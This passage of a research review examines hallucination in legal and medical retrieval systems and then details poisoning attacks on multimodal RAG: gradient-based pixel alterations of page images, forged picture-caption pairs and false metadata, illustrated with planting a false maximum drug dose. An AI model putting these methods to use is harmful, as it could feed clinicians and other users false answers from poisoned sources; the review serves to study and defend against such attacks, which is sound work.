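A model can be given the right document and still answer from its training data. Magesh and colleagues asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. Ask Practical Law AI described the standard as current law, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the change, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model's training data probably contained far more text from the years when the old rule applied, though nobody outside the company can confirm this.

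In medical imaging, models can make the opposite mistake. *RULE* (2024) studied vision-language models that answer questions about medical images, such as chest X-rays, using retrieved text. The models sometimes answered wrongly because they followed the retrieved text. *RULE* collected such cases and used them to train the models to balance the text against what they had already learned. This reduced the error rate by 42.9% on average and the rate of over-reliance by 47.3%.

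That training suits questions about an X-ray, where a report on another patient should not outweigh the image. It might do harm in a system for dosing questions, where the current guideline should override the model's stored knowledge. A designer has to decide which source should take priority for each kind of question.

Citations to real cases can also mislead readers. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI described an older California ruling as good law and cited the case that overturned it. In both answers the link works and the case exists, so a lawyer has to read the case to find the error. Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the product hides citations to overruled cases, which would remove the reader's best chance of noticing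 the error.

Magesh and colleagues set a stricter standard than the usual check for groundedness. Even a faithful summary of a case fails their test if the case is from the wrong jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for the same approach, with date, court and procedural stage as part of the test. For the doctor, this would mean checking that the cited guideline contains the number, is current and covers patients with kidney disease.

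Multimodal systems face a further difficulty when they search written summaries of tables and figures. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tax compliance, warns that a model may omit a crucial qualifier from such a summary. If the system uses the summary as evidence, an auditor cannot easily trace the answer to the original cell.

### Later legal tests

In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three legal research tools scored 78–81% for accuracy on questions they could answer, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The test used 200 questions from US law firms, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products reached 74–78% and practising lawyers working without generative AI reached 69%. ChatGPT could search the web, so the test compared two kinds of retrieval.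 The legal tools' main advantage was their sources, which scored six points higher on average.

These figures look much better than those from 2024, but they don't show how much the products improved. The questions differed and included hints about which courts' law to search. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and some participants were customers of Vals AI. Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders did not take part. Old weaknesses remained. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, and ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a law or judgment but answered from memory anyway.

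Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems from two retrievers and four models. They tested them on 149 English questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 French questions about a national civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of a system's answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. With GPT-5, replacing a retriever that matches words with one that compares embeddings raised this rate on the GDPR questions from 20.1% to 36.2%. The choice of retriever therefore still matters with a stronger model, and the more modern retriever is not always safer.

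Only 1.5% of the better GPT-5 system's claims about the GDPR failed, but it made about 18 claims per answer, so one answer in five contained a failed claim. The paper also reports a rate that counts only contradicted claims. This rate is a poor basis for comparison because for some systems it is higher than the broader rate, which should include it.

Errors from such tools reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted filing legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers all kinds of AI, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct. Its counts therefore show that the problem persists, but not how often retrieval fails. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds that studies of legal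 AI measure different tasks, each at a single point in time, so they can't be read as a trend.

### Medicine and finance

Medical studies often test retrieval of similar cases rather than guidelines. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that finds earlier cases to help draft the conclusion of a radiology report. With its best settings, the system reached a recall@5 of 97.5%. A search counted as successful if any of the first five cases shared a positive diagnosis label with the query. The other four could have different diagnoses, and the matching case could differ in severity or position. The study also measured how much each report refers to the retrieved cases, but a report can refer to a case that doesn't support its conclusion.

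Annual reports are a hard test for retrieval because each year's report repeats the headings and layout of the last. *Evaluating Modern RAG* (2026) used IBM annual reports from 2005 to 2023. A question about 2014 revenue can match many near-identical tables, and a table from the wrong year contains a plausible figure with a real source. The test set also rewords each question up to three times to check whether retrieval depends on exact phrasing.

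*MCite-RL* (2026) tested citations on FinRAGBench-V, a benchmark of financial charts and tables, but used only questions whose evidence is in a single image. An analyst who compares debt across two years or checks a chart against a footnote needs evidence from more than one image. These tests cover the kinds of error that are likely with filings, but they don't measure how often a bank's own system makes them.

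### Compared with a model working alone

Models usually still answer better with retrieved documents than without them. In *Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models for Medical VQA* (2025), a model's Rouge-L score on questions about wounds, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 23.50 with a few worked examples in the prompt to 43.31 when the system retrieved similar past questions and their answers. Some of this gain may come from matching the expected wording more closely rather than from better medical content, although a second model that graded the answers also preferred those written with retrieval. Adding retrieved images improved one score further but slightly lowered a few others, because some images were barely relevant.

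*Commit or Abstain?* compares the 17–33% hallucination rate of commercial legal tools with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The second figure comes from an earlier study with different questions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by putting their own questions to GPT-4 without a database, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. However, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also declined more questions than GPT-4 did. When only answered questions are counted, Lexis+ AI was the only tool clearly more reliable than GPT-4.

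## Page images altered to capture search results and answers

An attacker who wants the doctor to read a false maximum dose must get a planted page retrieved and then get the model to follow it. When the system processes pages as images, the attacker can try to do both by changing pixel colours without changing the words on the page.

### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

At ColPali's resolution of 448 × 448 pixels, a page image is a list of 602,112 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the similarity score, which is how fast the score would change as each value increases slightly. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the score, then computes the gradient again and repeats.

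The individual changes can be tiny because their effects add up. If gᵢ is the gradient for value i, and no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible rise in the score is roughly

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

If changing one value by ε raises the similarity by a millionth, changing all 602,112 values raises it by about 0.6, a large increase on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. The formula holds only for small changes, so attacks take many short steps.

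An attacker can't change text in tiny steps, as they can with pixels. A text retriever looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary, which has no entry halfway between "dose" and "limit". The gradient may point towards a better embedding, but usually no token has that embedding. HotFlip, a common attack on text retrievers, therefore uses the gradient only to pick promising replacement tokens and swaps them in. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) used HotFlip to write planted documents of 50 tokens, each aimed at a cluster of similar queries. The attacker can change only those 50 tokens, and each change replaces a whole token, which a reader can see.

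### Three ways to alter a page

In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues describe what they believe are the first attacks of this kind on page-image retrievers. They tested three methods, each of which alters an ordinary screenshot to raise its similarity to a chosen set of queries.

Direct change edits the page's own pixels. With x for the image, g for the gradient of the similarity and α for the step size, each step is

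x ← clip(x + α · sign(g))

where "clip" keeps every value within the range of valid colours. To limit the damage, the attacker can update only the p% of values with the largest gradients at each step. The method still leaves noticeable patches of noise, though the text becomes easier to read as p falls.

In the added-noise method, the attacker optimizes a separate layer of noise, starting from zero, and adds it to the original page at the end. The page then looks blurred, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a user might mistake it for one that had not finished loading.

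The margin method shrinks the page slightly, adds a white border and alters only that border. All the original content remains, surrounded by visible noise.

Changing more of the image improves its ranking but makes the changes easier for a person to notice. Visible changes are a problem for a drug supplier that wants doctors to find and believe its leaflet, but less of a problem for a saboteur who only wants to push useful pages out of the results. The researchers judged visibility by looking at examples themselves, so their study doesn't show how often a hospital's document staff would notice an altered page.

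### From ten known questions to unseen ones

The attack is strongest when the attacker knows the questions. Zhuang and colleagues took ten questions from a Wikipedia test set and had ChatGPT write nine similar ones for each, which gave ten groups of ten. They then altered 100 of the least relevant pages in a collection of 1.2 million screenshots. With visible changes, every altered page ranked first for every question in its target group, for all three methods and both retrievers, ColPali and DSE (which stores a single embedding per page).

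Much smaller changes were often enough to get a page into the top five. One starting page reached the top five for all the target questions when the researchers updated only 0.5% to 1% of the values per step, or when they added a 3% margin. Smaller changes were needed for ColPali than for DSE. Making an altered page took about 10 minutes for DSE and 20 for ColPali on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so cost is unlikely to deter anyone who can rent one.

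It is harder to make a page that will be retrieved for questions the attacker has never seen. The researchers optimised each page on about 30,000 training questions and tested it on 3,610 others from the same source. They planted one page at a time and allowed visible changes. The table gives the share of unseen questions for which the page was retrieved.

| Method | DSE, ranked first | DSE, top ten | ColPali, ranked first | ColPali, top ten |
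|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change | 11.8% | 41.9% | 10.3% | 26.4% |
| Added noise | 11.4% | 41.0% | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Margin (20%) | 10.8% | 40.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |

The figures of 41.9% and 26.4% are the shares of questions for which the page ranked in the top ten. A system that passes only five pages to the generator would have included the page for 32.4% of questions with DSE and 20.5% with ColPali. The choice of method made little difference with DSE, but only direct change worked well on ColPali. According to the study, these rates are notably higher than those of equivalent attacks on text retrievers.

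The researchers also added a page optimised on Wikipedia questions to the ten ViDoRe collections, where both the documents and the questions were unfamiliar. Results varied widely. With direct change, the page reached DSE's top five for 69% of questions on DocVQA, a set of scanned documents, but for only 3% on the healthcare collection. ColPali's figures were 20% and 5%. On a collection of French documents, the page reached the top five for 1% of questions with DSE and none with ColPali.

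Planting 100 such pages raised the healthcare figures to 42% for DSE and 29% for ColPali. But the healthcare collection has only 1,000 genuine pages, so the attacker would have supplied one page in eleven. This part of the study used a single starting page, so its figures are less certain than those in the table.

### Adding a false answer

Getting a page retrieved satisfies only one of the two conditions for poisoning. Shereen and colleagues optimise the image for the generator at the same time. They write the attacker's objective as a loss, a number that the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

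L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G

The retrieval loss L_R adds up the image's similarity to all the questions the attacker wants to leave alone and subtracts its similarity to the target questions. It therefore falls as the image becomes more similar to the target questions and less similar to the others. The generation loss L_G measures how improbable the desired reply is under the model, given the image. The desired reply is the attacker's for a target question and the correct answer for any other question. The weights λ_R and λ_G set how much each loss counts, and the researchers set them to 2 and 1, respectively.

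A targeted attack on the hospital might cover only the question about the maximum dose, with "25 mg" as the desired reply. The loss would penalise an image that was also retrieved for questions about asthma, because appearing there might expose the attack. The universal attack targets every question, and the desired reply is the same useless one each time.

Both attacks took 250 steps and could change a colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a white background could become no darker than 247. In the published examples, the altered page is almost indistinguishable from the original.

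They used two ViDoRe collections. One has 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence (AI) and 100 questions, and the other has 1,538 pages of sustainability reports from restaurant companies and 52 questions. For the universal attack, they trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, which left only 20 test questions in the AI collection and about 10 in the other. They repeated each attack from five starting images. The retrievers were ColPali, GME (which stores one embedding per page and was trained partly on documents) and CLIP, an older model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. The generators were three small VLMs with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

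### One page for every question

The universal attack took over searches that used CLIP but largely failed with the document retrievers. The ranges in the table cover the three generators. The top-five figures for the AI collection come from a version of the test with reworded questions.

| Retriever | AI collection, ranked first | AI collection, top five | Restaurant reports, ranked first | Restaurant reports, top five |
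|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90–98% | 100% | 71–73% | 96–98% |
| GME | 0% | 17–20% | 0% | 9–13% |
| ColPali | 0% | 4–8% | 4–5% | 5–7% |

The universal attack did the most harm to CLIP, which is a poor choice for documents even without an attack. Before the attack, CLIP ranked a correct page first for only 17% of the reworded questions in the AI collection, compared with 51% for GME and 61% for ColPali. But many people download CLIP, and a developer who builds a page-image system from familiar parts might well use it.

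The generators were much easier to manipulate. When the researchers put only the altered page in the prompt, replies about the restaurant reports had an average similarity of 0.68 to 1.00 to the reply the attacker wanted, where 1 means word for word. The lowest value came from an image optimised against ColPali. Images optimised against GME scored 0.98 or more with every generator, even though GME never ranked them first. In these tests the retriever mainly protected the system, and that protection is lost if the page gets into the prompt some other way, for instance because its visible content happens to suit the question.

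### One page for one question

A supplier promoting a single product needs only a targeted attack. Shereen and colleagues targeted one question in the AI collection, and the altered page ranked first in every run with CLIP, in 60–80% of runs with GME and in 40–60% with ColPali. These percentages are based on five runs, one for each starting image, so 60% means three runs. In the targeted attack on the restaurant reports, the page ranked first in every run with all three retrievers, so ColPali's failures in the AI collection may be due as much to that question as to ColPali.

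The attack produced the false answer less reliably. For the restaurant reports, when images were optimised against ColPali, the replies had an average similarity of only 0.40 to 0.46 with the attacker's text, compared with at least 0.78 for the other two retrievers. The best individual runs reached 0.82 to 1.00, so results ranged from almost complete success to almost none. Averages in this range can be weak evidence that the attack worked, since an image that had no effect in the AI collection still scored about 0.46. This is presumably because a false answer to a question shares much of its wording with a true one.

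An attacker may not need gradients. The researchers also asked two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to draw an image that the system would retrieve for the question and that would lead it to the false answer. Gemini's images ranked first at least as often as the altered pages did, but the resulting replies were less similar to the attacker's text. The researchers class this as a black-box attack, although their published prompt names the retriever and the generator. Those names probably help a chat model little, since a page showing the question and an answer to it will obviously match the question.

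For one known question, altering a page's pixels adds little to its ranking but helps conceal the attack. An altered page can look like an unrelated document, while anyone who opens a generated page can see its false claim. The altered page's ranking also depends more on the question's exact wording, at least with ColPali, where rewording the question cut the share of runs in which the page ranked first from 60% to 20%.

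An earlier version of the paper reported a retrieval rate of 1.000 for the single question with every retriever, apparently from one run each, and a page made by a GPT model also reached 1.000. That version tested five related questions as well, all with the same intended false reply. ColPali returned the altered page first for all five, but the replies had a similarity of only 0.098 to the intended one, so the attack captured the search without changing the answer as planned. In the version that Shereen and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, ColPali ranks the page first for only 12–20% of the five questions. These later figures should replace the earlier ones because they rest on more runs.

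### Why two studies disagree about ColPali

ColPali looks fairly vulnerable in Zhuang and colleagues' study, where a single page reached its top ten for 26.4% of unseen questions, and almost immune in Shereen and colleagues' study, where the universal page never ranked first in the AI collection. Part of the difference is that the first result counts any place in the top ten, while the second counts only first place. Zhuang and colleagues' page ranked first for 10.3% of questions, which is much closer to the 0–5% that Shereen and colleagues report.

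The rest of the gap probably comes from how much freedom and information the attacker had. The attack behind the 10.3% figure could give a pixel any valid colour, ran for 3,000 steps and was trained on about 30,000 questions. The other attack could change a pixel value by at most 8 levels, ran for 250 steps, was trained on 80 questions or fewer and also had to control the answer. When Zhuang and colleagues used the less visible noise method, the page ranked first for only 2.1% of questions.

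Both studies seem to use ViDoRe's collection of AI pages, which allows a closer comparison. A page that Zhuang and colleagues altered directly reached ColPali's top five for 12% of questions, although it had been optimised on Wikipedia. The universal image of Shereen and colleagues did so for 4–8% of the reworded questions, after training on questions from the same collection. The noise method did so for 6%. The stronger and more visible attack therefore did better than the subtler ones, whose results roughly agree. However, the differences are only a few percentage points, and the two studies used slightly different versions of ColPali.

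The results for known questions are harder to reconcile. Zhuang and colleagues ranked a page first for ten related questions every time, while Shereen and colleagues succeeded only 12–20% of the time with five. Again, Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on how much the attack could change pixels. Their ten questions were variations on one, whereas Shereen and colleagues used one question and its four nearest neighbours in the test set, according to the earlier version of their paper, and these may have much less in common. Shereen and colleagues' loss also pushes the page away from all other questions, which may work against the attack when some of those questions resemble the targets. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

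Both studies broadly suggest that in a hospital using ColPali, a single altered page is unlikely to disrupt most searches, but a page aimed at a few predictable questions has a good chance of being retrieved if the attacker knows the model and nobody inspects the page closely.

### Why document retrievers resist the universal attack

The modality gap probably explains CLIP's weakness. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, but they form separate clusters, and a query lies closer to other queries than to any genuine page. If an attacker alters an image so that its embedding moves to the middle of the query cluster, it outranks every genuine page.

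If a large set of queries have an average similarity of s to one another, a planted image whose embedding is at their centre has a similarity of about √s to a typical query. For example, if s is 0.7 in a retriever with a wide gap between query and page embeddings, the planted image scores about 0.84. If genuine pages never score above 0.3, the planted image ranks first for a typical query.

If there is no gap and queries are spread out by subject, close to the pages that answer them, the average similarity between queries might be 0.1. An image at their centre would then score only about 0.32, well below the right page at perhaps 0.6. The planted image could still outrank pages on other subjects and take third or fourth place, which would fit the 17–20% of reworded questions for which GME ranked it in the top five. These similarities are invented, but the relation between them holds for any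 retriever that compares single embeddings by cosine similarity.

Shereen and colleagues looked for the gap by plotting queries and pages from the AI collection in two dimensions. CLIP's queries and pages formed separate clusters, while those of ColPali and GME were mixed. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. A two-dimensional plot of a space with hundreds of dimensions can distort distances, and three retrievers are too few to establish that closing the gap makes a system safe.

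They also tested whether MaxSim accounts for ColPali's resistance by replacing that rule with three others and repeating the universal attack. The table shows how often the planted page ranked first when ColPali received the image with its usual text prompt.

| How ColPali compares query and page | Planted page ranked first |
|---|---|
| Best patch for each token (MaxSim) | 0% |
| Average over all patches | 25% |
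| Weighted average that favours better patches | 15% |
| One averaged embedding for the query and one for the page | 5% |

MaxSim seems to help, but it can't fully explain the result, because the planted page still failed for at least 75% of questions under every other rule. The test also has a weakness, because ColPali learned to rank pages with MaxSim and is probably worse at finding the right page under a different rule. A planted page might then come first because ColPali scored the right page poorly, even if the planted page was no more effective.

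MaxSim may also explain why ColPali was easier to attack than DSE for a few known questions but harder for thousands of unseen ones. A known question has perhaps a dozen tokens and a page has 1,024 patches, so the attacker can tune a patch to each token. Questions on every subject together contain far more words, and the planted page cannot match all of them well, while the genuine page already matches its own question well. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

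### When the attacker does not know the model

Computing gradients requires a copy of the model. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a hospital runs can optimise the page on a similar model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the hospital's model. In the earlier version of their paper, Shereen and colleagues found that neither the universal image nor the targeted one transferred to models it had not been optimised against.

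Optimizing one image against a shortlist of likely models worked better. The attacker adds up the losses for several retrievers and several generators and looks for an image that lowers the total. In the earlier version, an image made this way for a single question worked almost perfectly on all the models used to make it, except that it affected GME less when ColPali was also in the set. The universal form still failed with ColPali and GME. An attacker who can't identify the hospital's retriever may therefore succeed by covering the handful of free models that most developers use. This isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the hospital's model has to be on the shortlist.

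The published version tests sets of models that include the hospital's separately from sets that do not. It concludes that black-box attacks can succeed against chosen questions but not against all questions. That conclusion also covers the generated pages, which contain no optimised pixels, so it does not by itself prove that altered pixels work against an unknown model.

Later work sometimes treats poor transfer as settled. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient attacks on page images as having limited effect under black-box transfer, but the study it cites, *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026), involves neither documents nor retrieval. That study tested two VLMs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as shopping agents that look at screenshots of an online store and buy what the user asked for. The attacker altered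 a product photograph by up to 16 levels out of 255. Two attacks, BIM and PGD, used the VLM's own gradients. A third used only four CLIP image encoders as stand-ins for the VLM. The table gives the share of correct purchases over 630 trials for each combination of model and attack.

| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| BIM, gradients of the VLM | 47.4% | 93.5% |
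| PGD, gradients of the VLM | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Stand-in CLIP encoders | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The transferred attack did the most damage to both models, which counts against the claim that transfer is limited. LLaVA is an easy target because its image encoder is a CLIP model of the same type as one of the four stand-ins. Qwen's loss of only 13.8 percentage points is the part of the study that supports the claim.

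Qwen may also be less robust than it appears. An attacker with full access to a model can run the stand-in attack too, so white-box attacks that do worse than it were probably weaker than they could have been. In Shereen and colleagues' universal test, a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model gave the attacker's reply almost word for word, though the altered image filled the whole page instead of one corner of a screenshot. Paredes La Torre also counts every wrong purchase as a success for the attacker, including the 9.8% that LLaVA got wrong with no attack.

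The shopping test also gives some evidence on whether altered pixels survive processing. A hospital that receives a PDF turns each page into a new image, perhaps compresses it and then shrinks it for the retriever, and any of these steps could blur a change of 8 levels. Shereen and colleagues put their image straight into the knowledge base and leave compression and watermarks to future work. In the online store, the altered photograph reached the model only through a screenshot and still misled LLaVA in many trials. Some changes therefore survive being displayed and captured again, though it is unknown whether they survive a hospital's scanner.

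Transfer between retrievers can also work better than the document studies suggest. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) attacked models that match photographs with captions, using images optimised on a different model. When the query was text, its best method succeeded 65.3% of the time at rank one against ALBEF and 44.4% against a version of CLIP. At rank ten the rates fell to 42.9% and 23.7%. These attacks try to push the correct photograph out of the results, which gets harder as the list gets longer. An attacker who plants a page is trying to get it into the results, so a longer list makes that attack easier.

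Generators may be more exposed than retrievers. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) claims highly transferable black-box attacks on frontier multimodal models, which are far larger than the VLMs in the document studies. If the claim holds for page images, an attacker would no longer need to know which model writes the hospital's answers, but would still need to guess which model retrieves the pages.

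## False content in images, captions and metadata

An attacker can also plant a false dose without computing any gradients. A drug supplier could submit a leaflet with a dosing table, one wrong number and an ordinary caption, and the system would handle it like any other evidence. The false content can be in the picture, the text stored with it, or both. Which of these works depends on what the system searches and what it passes to the generator. If a system searches captions but gives the generator only the picture, a false caption can get an item retrieved but can't supply the answer.

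### False pictures with matching captions

In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) planted picture-caption pairs in a system that answers text questions. Its retriever, CLIP, compares the question with the stored pictures. In some set-ups, a VLM then reranks the top five pairs by relevance, and the generator receives the best one or two.

In the local attack, the attacker chooses one question and a wrong answer. If the question is about the colour of a singer's dress at a gala and the right answer is black, the attacker might choose white. GPT-4 writes a caption describing a white dress, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produces a matching picture. The attacker plants one such pair per question and needs no access to the system. In a stronger version, an attacker who knows the retriever also adjusts the picture's pixels to increase its similarity to the question.

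The test used 125 questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and 1,261 from WebQA, two benchmarks of general-knowledge questions. The researchers kept only questions that the VLMs LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat both got wrong without retrieval, so the models had little information from training that could contradict the forgery. The same two models did the reranking and answering. The table gives the share of questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer.

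| Attacker's access | Reranker | MMQA, LLaVA | MMQA, Qwen | WebQA, LLaVA | WebQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22.4% | 26.4% | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| None | Sees pictures | 36.8% | 38.4% | 19.6% | 16.6% |
| None | Sees pictures and captions | 40.0% | 46.4% | 20.2% | 15.3% |
| Retriever | None | 56.8% | 55.2% | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Retriever | Sees pictures and captions | 48.8% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 19.0% |

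The paper's headline rate of 56% therefore requires access to the retriever. Without it, the highest rate was 46.4%.

On MMQA, reranking made the black-box attack more successful. The planted pair had to rank first in CLIP's search when there was no reranker, but only in the top five when there was one. Its caption was written to answer the question, so it probably looked more relevant than most genuine captions.

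On WebQA, the generator received two pairs, so genuine evidence often appeared beside the forgery. Ha and colleagues think this let the model recover. Giving the attacker access to the retriever raised the share of planted pairs retrieved from 58.1% to 99.8%, but LLaVA's rate of false answers rose only from 19.4% to 23.0%.

The global attack tries to make every answer wrong. Its image starts as random noise, which the attacker optimises to exploit CLIP's modality gap. When the attacker had access only to the retriever, five planted pairs pushed almost all genuine evidence out of the results. When the attacker also had access to the reranker and generator, a single pair optimised to produce the reply "sorry" cut accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.6% on WebQA and between 1.6% and 23.2% on MMQA.

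The paper reports that one planted item reduced accuracy to 0% in a single WebQA set-up, where the system had answered only 22.7% of questions correctly before the attack. The global images also transferred poorly to other retrievers. ColPali and GME largely resisted a universal page, so this result is weak evidence about systems that use document retrievers.

### Questions that include a picture

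*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on systems that match a user's picture and question together against stored picture-text pairs. A doctor might use such a system by photographing a drug label and asking about it. Later papers call the attack MRAG-Corrupter.

In the simpler version, called dirty-label, the attacker puts a copy of the user's picture in the knowledge base. The attacker pairs it with the user's question and a false description written by GPT-4o, such as one that identifies the White House as Buckingham Palace. This requires no knowledge of the retriever, but a reviewer who compares the picture with the text can see that they disagree. In the clean-label version, the image generator DALL·E 3 draws a picture that fits the false description. An attacker who has the retriever then changes the picture's pixel values by up to 32 levels so that the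 embedding of the picture and its text resembles that of the user's query.

The attacks targeted 50 questions from each of two collections, InfoSeek (481,782 pairs) and OVEN (335,135 pairs), with five planted pairs per question. Averaged over eight VLMs, the dirty-label attack produced the attacker's answer for 98% of the InfoSeek questions and 94% of the OVEN questions. The clean-label attack did so for 90% and 86%, respectively.

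The system retrieved only three pairs, so the forgeries could fill every place, as in Zou and colleagues' main test. When it retrieved more than five pairs from InfoSeek, the clean-label success rate fell sharply, but the dirty-label rate stayed above 80%. In a separate test, the researchers removed duplicate images, which left one dirty-label pair per question, and the success rate fell to 54% on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN.

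The planted picture has to resemble the user's. When the researchers adapted Zou and colleagues' attack by pairing false text with unadjusted generated pictures, it worked on none of the InfoSeek questions and 2% of the OVEN questions. The attacker must therefore predict what the user will upload, which is realistic for a product photograph or a page from a public guideline, but not for a new patient's X-ray.

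### False captions on genuine pictures

In some collections, outsiders can edit the descriptions of pictures but not the pictures themselves. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attack only this metadata, meaning the captions, tags and alternative text stored with an image. Their attack, MM-MEPA, assumes that the system scores each entry as

score = α × S(question, picture) + (1 − α) × S(question, metadata)

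where α sets how much the picture counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the right entry has similarities of 0.3 for its picture and 0.5 for its caption, which gives a score of 0.40. Another entry's picture scores only 0.25, but the attacker rewrites its caption so that the caption's similarity to the question is 0.8. That entry now scores 0.525 and ranks above the right one. (These values are invented.)

A caption that merely repeats the question might not fit the picture, and an automatic check could catch the mismatch. In MM-MEPA, the attacker therefore has a language model write a batch of captions that all contain the false claim, discards those whose similarity to the picture is below a threshold τ, and plants the remaining caption that is most similar to the question. Measuring similarity requires an embedding model, so the attack is black-box only if the attacker uses a stand-in for the victim's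 model.

The researchers planted one caption per question, for 230 questions from MMQA and 2,511 from WebQA. The system retrieved one pair per question for MMQA and two for WebQA. The ranges in the table cover two older generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

| Benchmark | Retriever | Genuine evidence found before the attack | Planted caption retrieved | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 40–50% |
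| MMQA | FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 37–48% |
| MMQA | OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 40–53% |
| MMQA | SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 73–92% |
| WebQA | CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 52–65% |
| WebQA | FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 52–64% |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 55–67% |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 24–25% |

The headline attack success rate of more than 90% comes from SigLIP on MMQA. Before the attack, that retriever had found the right item for only 15.2% of the questions, which is too few for practical use. With the three retrievers that worked properly, the attack's success rate on MMQA was at most 53%.

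Even these rates are probably too high. The researchers counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared somewhere in the planted caption, and a short answer such as a name can appear there by coincidence, even if the model never received the caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MMQA, the reported success rate was 50.0%, although the retriever returned the planted caption for only 40.4% of questions and the generator received only one item. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm. On WebQA, accuracy with CLIP and LLaVA dropped from 38.3% to 7.9%.

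An attacker can put false text in several parts of a PDF, including its figure captions, title and the alternative text that screen readers use. The MM-MEPA attack works best on systems that index this text and also show it to the generator. It has no effect if a hospital ignores the supplied text and has its own model describe each figure.

### A false detail in the picture alone

In August 2026, Liang and colleagues published Vis-Poison, an attack that also works on systems that write their own captions. They assume that the attacker plants one picture per question, controls none of the text stored with it, and has no access to the retriever, captioning model or generator.

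The attacker starts with a genuine picture that answers the question and changes only the detail that determines the answer. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, the forged picture shows the same rooster with a different number of toes. A captioning model will probably describe a rooster without mentioning its feet, so the caption and its embedding stay close to those of the original. If the system embeds the picture directly, that embedding also stays close, because most of the picture hasn't changed. The generator then answers the question from the altered feet and gives the false number.

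The researchers checked both parts of this explanation. In a small VLM, attention covered the whole rooster during captioning but moved to the foot when the question asked about toes. They also compared 180 forged pictures with their originals and found a cosine distance below 0.2 for 88.3% of the caption embeddings and 98.9% of the image embeddings.

To make each forgery, Gemma 4-31B generated a wrong answer and instructions for editing the picture. An image editor, FLUX.2, made the edits, and Gemma checked whether the result supported the wrong answer. The process needed only one consumer graphics card. A single attempt produced a usable forgery for 4,416 of 6,046 WebQA questions.

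In the main test, the researchers placed 1,260 of these forgeries in collections of 1,000 to 30,000 everyday photographs from the COCO and Flickr30k datasets, and the system retrieved one picture for each question. With 30,000 entries, a forgery ranked first for 57% to 88% of questions, depending on the collection and on the model that wrote the captions or embedded the pictures. In tests of retrieval and generation together, six current generators, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave the attacker's answer for 40.16% to 65.40% of questions.

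These rates cover only the 73% of questions for which the attacker succeeded in making a forgery. They work out to roughly 29% to 48% of all the questions attempted, though an attacker could try again after a failure.

The retrieval test was also easier than a real attack would be. Liang and colleagues describe adding each forgery to a set of photographs unrelated to the question, without the genuine picture. Few holiday photographs or street scenes would match a question about the drainpipes of a named English pub, for example. Passing three pictures to the generator instead of one reduced the rate of false answers only from 70.6% to 63.1%, but the two extra pictures probably contained nothing that contradicted the forgery.

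### Models that already know the answer

A forged picture might succeed only because the generator could not have answered correctly without a picture. To test this, Liang and colleagues first asked the generator each question without a picture, then with either the genuine or the forged one. They defined three measures.

| Measure | Answer without a picture | Picture then supplied | What counts |
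|---|---|---|---|
| Poison override rate | Right | Forged | The attacker's answer |
| Poison induction rate | Not right | Forged | The attacker's answer |
| Clean help rate | Not right | Genuine | The right answer |

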